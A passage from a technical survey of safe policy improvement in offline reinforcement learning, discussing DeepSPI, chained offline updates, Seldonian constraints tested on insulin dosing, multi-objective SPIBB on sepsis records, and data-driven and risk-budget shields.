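This theorem compares each policy with the previous one, and its errors must be averaged over the previous policy's behavior. An online algorithm can measure these errors again after every update, but an operator with a fixed log can measure them only for the policy that collected it. For that operator, the theorem covers only one update. At γ = 0.99, that update can raise an action's probability from 50% to at most 50.5%. Going from 1% to near certainty would take more than 450 updates, each with new data. The theorem also uses the true average errors,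 so it has no error probability δ. An appendix gives a version with confidence bounds for the offline setting.

Even online, the guarantee requires a very accurate model. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 300 even if the model predicts every next state perfectly. That is more than the largest possible difference in value between two policies, which is 200 if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

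Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games with added randomness. Its aggregate scores were higher than those of PPO, a standard online algorithm, and of PPO with a similar world model but no limit on how far the model's training can move the policy. DeepSPI also predicted next states more accurately. But it used a public PPO implementation's default Atari settings, with γ = 0.99 and a clipping range of 0.9 to 1.1 for changes in probability. At that γ, the theorem requires probabilities to change by a factor below 1.0101, and clipping discourages larger changes but doesn't prevent them. The scores show that the algorithm learns well, but they don't test the guarantee. A variant that improved the policy entirely inside the world model, the case closest to the theorem, learned in several games but had a lower median score than the comparison methods.

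### One improvement step or several?

Offline methods can also change the policy in small steps, but they collect no new data between steps. The simplest approach estimates the values of actions under the baseline and improves the policy once. Other methods update the policy repeatedly but keep its actions close to the logged ones throughout. TD3+BC, for example, maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for the squared distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones.

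In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) compare TD3+BC with a chain of up to four policies. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, and each later one stays close to the policy before it. A setting T controls the total step size, which the chain divides equally among its policies. They ran both methods on nine simulated-robot tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with four random seeds each. The table gives average scores, and "failures" are combinations of task and setting that averaged below 20.

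| Total step T | TD3+BC: score | TD3+BC: failures | Four-policy chain: score | Four-policy chain: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 0% | 69.1 | 1.9% |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 27.8% | 79.9 | 0% |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 66.7% | 41.4 | 37.5% |

So a single step is nearly as good when the setting is cautious, but the chain still works at bolder ones, and it isn't clear why. Moving the reference point doesn't explain the gain, because the average score was 0.7 points higher when Choi and colleagues kept every later policy close to the first one instead of the one just before it. The chain's first policy also takes a smaller step and supplies the actions used to train the value estimates, which may matter more. With another way of extracting the policy, longer chains sometimes collapsed on expert data where a single step did well.

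They also prove a lower bound on the improvement from a chain. Because each policy must score at least as well as its predecessor after paying for the distance between them, the total gain is at least

Σ distanceₖ² / (2hₖ) − Σ ξₖ − 2ε

where hₖ is the size of step k, ξₖ is the error in optimising it, and ε is the largest error in the estimated objective. The error ε enters only twice, however many steps there are. But this bound isn't an SPI guarantee. It measures gain as the average value of the policy's actions in the logged states, although the new policy may visit other states. It also assumes that the value estimates stay fixed during the chain, whereas in the main experiments they kept changing. And nothing in the method provides a value for ε.

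An operator would still have to choose T from the log. Choi and colleagues identified the range of T that worked well only after seeing the scores. When they chose T on two types of robot and applied it to a third, the results were mixed.

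## Is doing no worse than the baseline enough?

The guarantees so far compare policies by their average total reward, which can rise while a policy becomes more dangerous. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 for each delivery and a penalty of 1,000 on any day when it hits someone. The baseline makes 50 deliveries a day and hits someone on 1% of days, so its average daily reward is 490. A new policy makes 60 deliveries a day and hits someone on 3% of days, so its average is 570. The new policy passes the SPI test even when no loss is allowed, although it hits someone on three times as many days.

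A bigger penalty could reverse this. The two policies tie at 5,000 per accident, and above that the baseline scores higher. But users can calculate that figure only if they already know how productive and how dangerous both policies are.

SPI also assumes that the baseline is safe, so if the baseline hits someone on 1% of days, a new policy that does the same would pass. SPIBB can even require the new policy to keep a dangerous behavior. If the baseline sometimes drives into a forklift lane and the log has few examples of this, the new policy must do so equally often.

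### Conditions with their own error probabilities

One remedy is to separate what a policy should achieve from what it must not do. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms that do this "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer looks for an algorithm, alg, that solves

maximise f(alg), subject to Pr( gᵢ(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for i = 1, …, n

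Here f measures how useful the algorithm is, D is the log and alg(D) is the policy computed from D. Each gᵢ measures one kind of undesirable behaviour, and a positive value means too much of it. Each condition has its own error probability δᵢ.

In their version for reinforcement learning, the user supplies a function rᵢ that scores a whole trajectory, and

gᵢ(π) = expected rᵢ under the baseline − expected rᵢ under π

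For the robot, rᵢ could be −1 on a day with an accident and 0 otherwise. The condition then requires the new policy to have no more accidents than the baseline, however many deliveries it makes. The user has to recognise accidents in the record but doesn't have to know which policies cause them.

SPI with no allowed loss is the special case with one condition, where rᵢ is the ordinary reward. With more conditions, the error probabilities add up, so five conditions at 5% each allow up to a 25% chance that at least one fails.

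The procedure is the same as HCPI's, except that the candidate must pass a separate test for each condition. The framework also permits fixed limits, such as accidents on at most 0.5% of days, which would rule out a policy as dangerous as the robot's baseline. But if the algorithm finds no solution, the baseline stays in use and continues to exceed the limit.

### A test on insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. A formula with two adjustable settings determines the insulin dose before each meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The reward penalises a low reading twice as heavily as a high one equally far from the target. A separate condition, with δ = 0.05, requires that low blood sugar be no worse than under the initial policy.

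The initial policy drew new settings at random each day from a range that a physician might propose. The algorithm then chose among 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. The settings stay fixed all day, and the estimate for a range is essentially an average over the logged days whose settings fell within it, so this design avoids the huge importance weights of long horizons. Five months of data give each range about 38 such days. The algorithm tested all 27 ranges on the same log, using a union bound.

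Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm that chose the range with the best estimated reward often made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. If its true error rate had been 5%, 200 trials would almost certainly have included a failure. Thomas and colleagues call it only "quasi-Seldonian", the counterpart of "semi-safe" in HCPI, because its bounds came from the t-test.

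### No loss on any objective

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, bring separate conditions into the SPIBB family. The environment gives d different rewards, and ρₖ is a policy's performance on the k-th. The guarantee they want is

Pr( ρₖ(π, M) ≥ ρₖ(π₀, M) − ζ for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ

Among policies that satisfy the guarantee for each reward, the user wants the one with the highest weighted sum Σ λₖρₖ, with weights λₖ of their choosing. The guarantee has to apply to each reward separately because a large gain on one can hide a loss on another in the weighted sum, as it did for the robot. A badly chosen weight may then reduce the improvement, but it can't make a policy with more accidents than the baseline acceptable.

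The algorithm builds on Soft-SPIBB. In each state it solves a linear program that maximises the weighted value, subject to Soft-SPIBB's error budget ε and one further condition for each reward:

Σ π(a | s) · Aₖ(s,a) ≥ 0, summing over all actions a

The advantage Aₖ(s,a) is how much better action a is on reward k than the baseline's average in state s, according to the estimated model. The baseline always meets these conditions. They apply to each state separately, so the policy can't be slightly more dangerous in one state even if that would make it much safer in another.

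The theorem limits the loss on every reward to εVmax/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding rewards barely weakens this guarantee, because they all share the same transition probabilities, which account for most of the uncertainty. In a 25-state grid, going from one reward to 1,000 would raise the total error probability by about 0.003% of its value.

The proof applies Soft-SPIBB's first theorem to each reward, and the advantage conditions ensure that the policy meets that theorem's requirement. But the proof therefore also relies on the theorem's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which Scholl and colleagues could not justify.

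### Pits and sepsis

The first experiment used random 10 × 10 grids in which about 30% of cells were pits. One reward favoured reaching the goal quickly and the other penalised time in pits. For each log size, Satija and colleagues ran 12 combinations of weights and baseline quality on 100 grids. A run failed if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either reward, and the permitted failure rate was 10%.

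Maximising the weighted sum in the estimated model failed often at every log size. Adding the advantage conditions without the error budget reduced failures, but they were still frequent on small logs, where the estimated advantages were unreliable. Multi-objective SPIBB and a multi-objective version of HCPI kept their failure rates below 10%, although SPIBB failed more often at ε = 1 than at 0.1. As with Soft-SPIBB, these low failure rates are empirical and don't follow from the theorem. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a loss of ten times Vmax, which is more than any policy could lose.

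With more than 17 rewards, both methods became very conservative and often could do no better than return the baseline. Adding objectives barely affects the statistical bound, but each one rules out more changes to the policy.

The second experiment used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The main reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. A second reward penalised treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times in similar cases. The table shows estimated results with all the weight on survival.

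| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Best weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Best weighted sum, with advantage conditions | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Multi-objective HCPI | 66.0 | 13.4 |

The unrestricted policy doubled the rare-treatment penalty. It also recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 patient states where doctors usually give none. Its estimated return of 97.7 is hard to believe, because it would mean that almost 99% of patients survived, compared with 86% in the records. The two safer methods avoided the rare treatments but gained little.

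With equal weights, multi-objective SPIBB did much better, at 86.8 for survival and 2.5 for rare treatments. But the unrestricted policy did equally well with those weights, so the weights had already removed the conflict. Satija and colleagues describe such weights as rare. They also caution that these estimates from old logs don't show that any of the policies is ready for use. They ran SPIBB with δ = 1, so it had no formal guarantee in this test.

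### Building a shield from a log

Multi-objective SPIBB still measures danger relative to the baseline. A shield instead sets a fixed limit on risk and removes the actions that exceed it. Shields come from formal verification and normally require a known model of everything relevant to safety. Galesloot and colleagues build one from logged data. Their method still requires the unsafe states, the target states and the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each action but not their probabilities.

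They first build an interval MDP, which gives each possible transition a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. The range extends on either side of the estimate by

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s,a)) )

where δ_T is the total error probability δ_I divided by the number of possible transitions. The ranges then contain all the true probabilities at once with probability at least 1 − δ_I. Strictly, this holds when they are centred on the observed frequencies. The experiments centred them on estimates that include a prior, which can be quite different when data are scarce. In one benchmark, an outcome seen in 20 out of 20 trials, with four outcomes possible, enters the model as 67%.

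The next step is to find the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This probability, V, is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Elsewhere,

Q(s,a) = min over P in the ranges of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

The shield keeps action a in state s only if Q(s,a) > 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk. With θ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose an action led to the target in 95% of its trials and to an unsafe state in the rest, and the model has 100 possible transitions with δ_I = 0.1. After 100 trials, η is 0.19, so the worst-case probability of reaching the target is 0.95 − 0.19 = 0.76 and the shield removes the action. After 200 trials with the same success rate, the worst-case probability rises to 0.81, so the shield keeps it.

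The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ_I, every action the shield keeps also has a success probability of at least 1 − θ in the true environment, if the agent then takes the safest possible actions. It assumes that at least one action passes in every state. In states where no action passes, the practical version keeps the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others close to it, with no guarantee that they meet the limit.

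### Better than which baseline?

Before running SPIBB, Galesloot and colleagues also remove the unsafe actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the rest. SPIBB then copies this shielded baseline wherever data are scarce. Shielded DUIPI, their other variant, gives removed actions a value of minus infinity and starts from the same shielded baseline.

The new policy is therefore meant to improve on the shielded baseline, which may perform worse than the original. In the earlier four-action example, the baseline probabilities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the estimated values were 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose action 2 is too risky and the graph shows that the others can't lead to an unsafe state. The shielded baseline takes actions 1, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which lowers the estimated value from 0.60 to 0.54. Only action 1 is now both safe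 and well observed, so SPIBB can't change anything, and the final policy is worse than the original baseline. This loss may be acceptable if action 2 really is dangerous, but not if it failed the test only because the log was short.

The new policy also takes the two uncertain actions half the time, compared with 30% under the original baseline. SPIBB's performance theorem doesn't cover this case, because the log comes from the original baseline, not the shielded one. Galesloot and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best policy it allows in the shielded estimated model, but they don't prove a bound on how that policy performs in the true environment.

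### Four benchmarks

The experiments compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without the shield, using 1,000 runs and a baseline estimated from each log.

| Environment | States | Unsafe outcome | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 50 | Falling into a trap | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Going over the waterfall | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Falling through a hole | 0.2 |
| Pac-Man | 117,649 | Being caught by a ghost | 0.01 |

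The shielded methods generally performed better than the unshielded ones with small logs, especially in the worst 1% of runs, and about as well with large logs. The difference was greatest in Pac-Man, where even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never scored below zero, but with little data they often avoided the goal as well as the holes.

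These gains probably owe more to the extra information about the environment than to proven limits on risk. An action that could lead directly to an unsafe state can pass the shield's check only if η is below θ. By the formula, this takes about 120 observations in Frozen Lake and more than 80,000 in Pac-Man. Where every action carries such a risk, a small log can't satisfy the theorem's assumption, and the shield falls back on the actions with the lowest estimated worst-case risk. That can still be very useful, because the graph shows which moves can't end in a hole even if nobody has tried them, and the unshielded methods lacked this information.

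Galesloot and colleagues judged safety mainly from the scores. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a policy with a negative score must sometimes enter one, but a policy with a positive score may enter one too. Avoiding danger also raised the score, unlike in the warehouse example. In Wet Chicken, the target is the edge of the waterfall, so the safety condition doesn't cover what happens after the boat gets there.

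### When small risks add up

A more basic problem remains even when the shield has the exact probabilities. Suppose a robot can drive home, which carries no risk, or collect a load of ore, which destroys it 10% of the time and otherwise returns it to the same place. If it collects one load and then drives home, it survives with probability 90%, so collecting passes at θ = 0.2.

When the robot returns, the same calculation applies, so the shield allows it to collect again. After ten loads, the probability that the robot has been destroyed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If ore is valuable enough, the best policy that the shield allows is to keep collecting until the robot is destroyed, because the policy never has to take the safe way home that each decision leaves.

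Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk "for tractability purposes". They call a policy "θ-safe" if it uses only actions that pass the test. Such a policy's total probability of failure can still exceed θ, although their abstract describes the method as "guaranteeing, with high probability, a safe policy".

A shield can close this gap by tracking how much risk remains. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes such a shield for environments whose safety-related probabilities are known. The policy starts with a risk budget p. At each step, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets can't exceed the current budget. An unsafe state needs a budget of 1, and any other state needs at least the risk that remains under the safest possible policy.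 These rules keep the probability of ever entering an unsafe state at or below p.

With a budget of 0.2, the ore robot can collect its first load if the budget q for a safe return satisfies

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.2

This gives q = 0.111. After a second load the same calculation leaves 0.012, which is less than the 0.1 risk of a third load, so the robot has to drive home, apart from a small chance of collecting once more. Two loads have a total risk of 19%, within the 20% limit.

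*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to interval models learned from data, which give a range for each transition probability. The expected budget must stay within the limit for every set of probabilities in these ranges. If the ranges contain the true environment, every policy that follows the shield has a total risk of at most p. The user doesn't need the transition graph if they know a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Once the lower bounds for the observed next states leave less than this minimum for the remaining probability, no other next state is possible.

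In the experiments, shields built from the observed frequencies alone often broke the safety limit with small or moderate samples, while the interval shields met it. With too little data, the interval method sometimes couldn't produce a shield. Each measurement used only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, which is too few to test very small risk limits, so the support for those limits comes from the theorem.

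Other recent methods also budget risk. *ProSh* (2025) tracks the expected cost a policy may still incur and doesn't need a known model, but its conditions hold only approximately. *RECREG* (2026) divides a total risk ε among the steps and switches to a backup policy when necessary. If the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the overall risk is at most ε.

None of these results guarantees that the learned policy is no worse than a baseline. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every state-action pair from a simulator, whereas a baseline's log may contain few or no trials of many actions. A version for SPI would also need a rule for states where copying the baseline would exceed the remaining risk budget.
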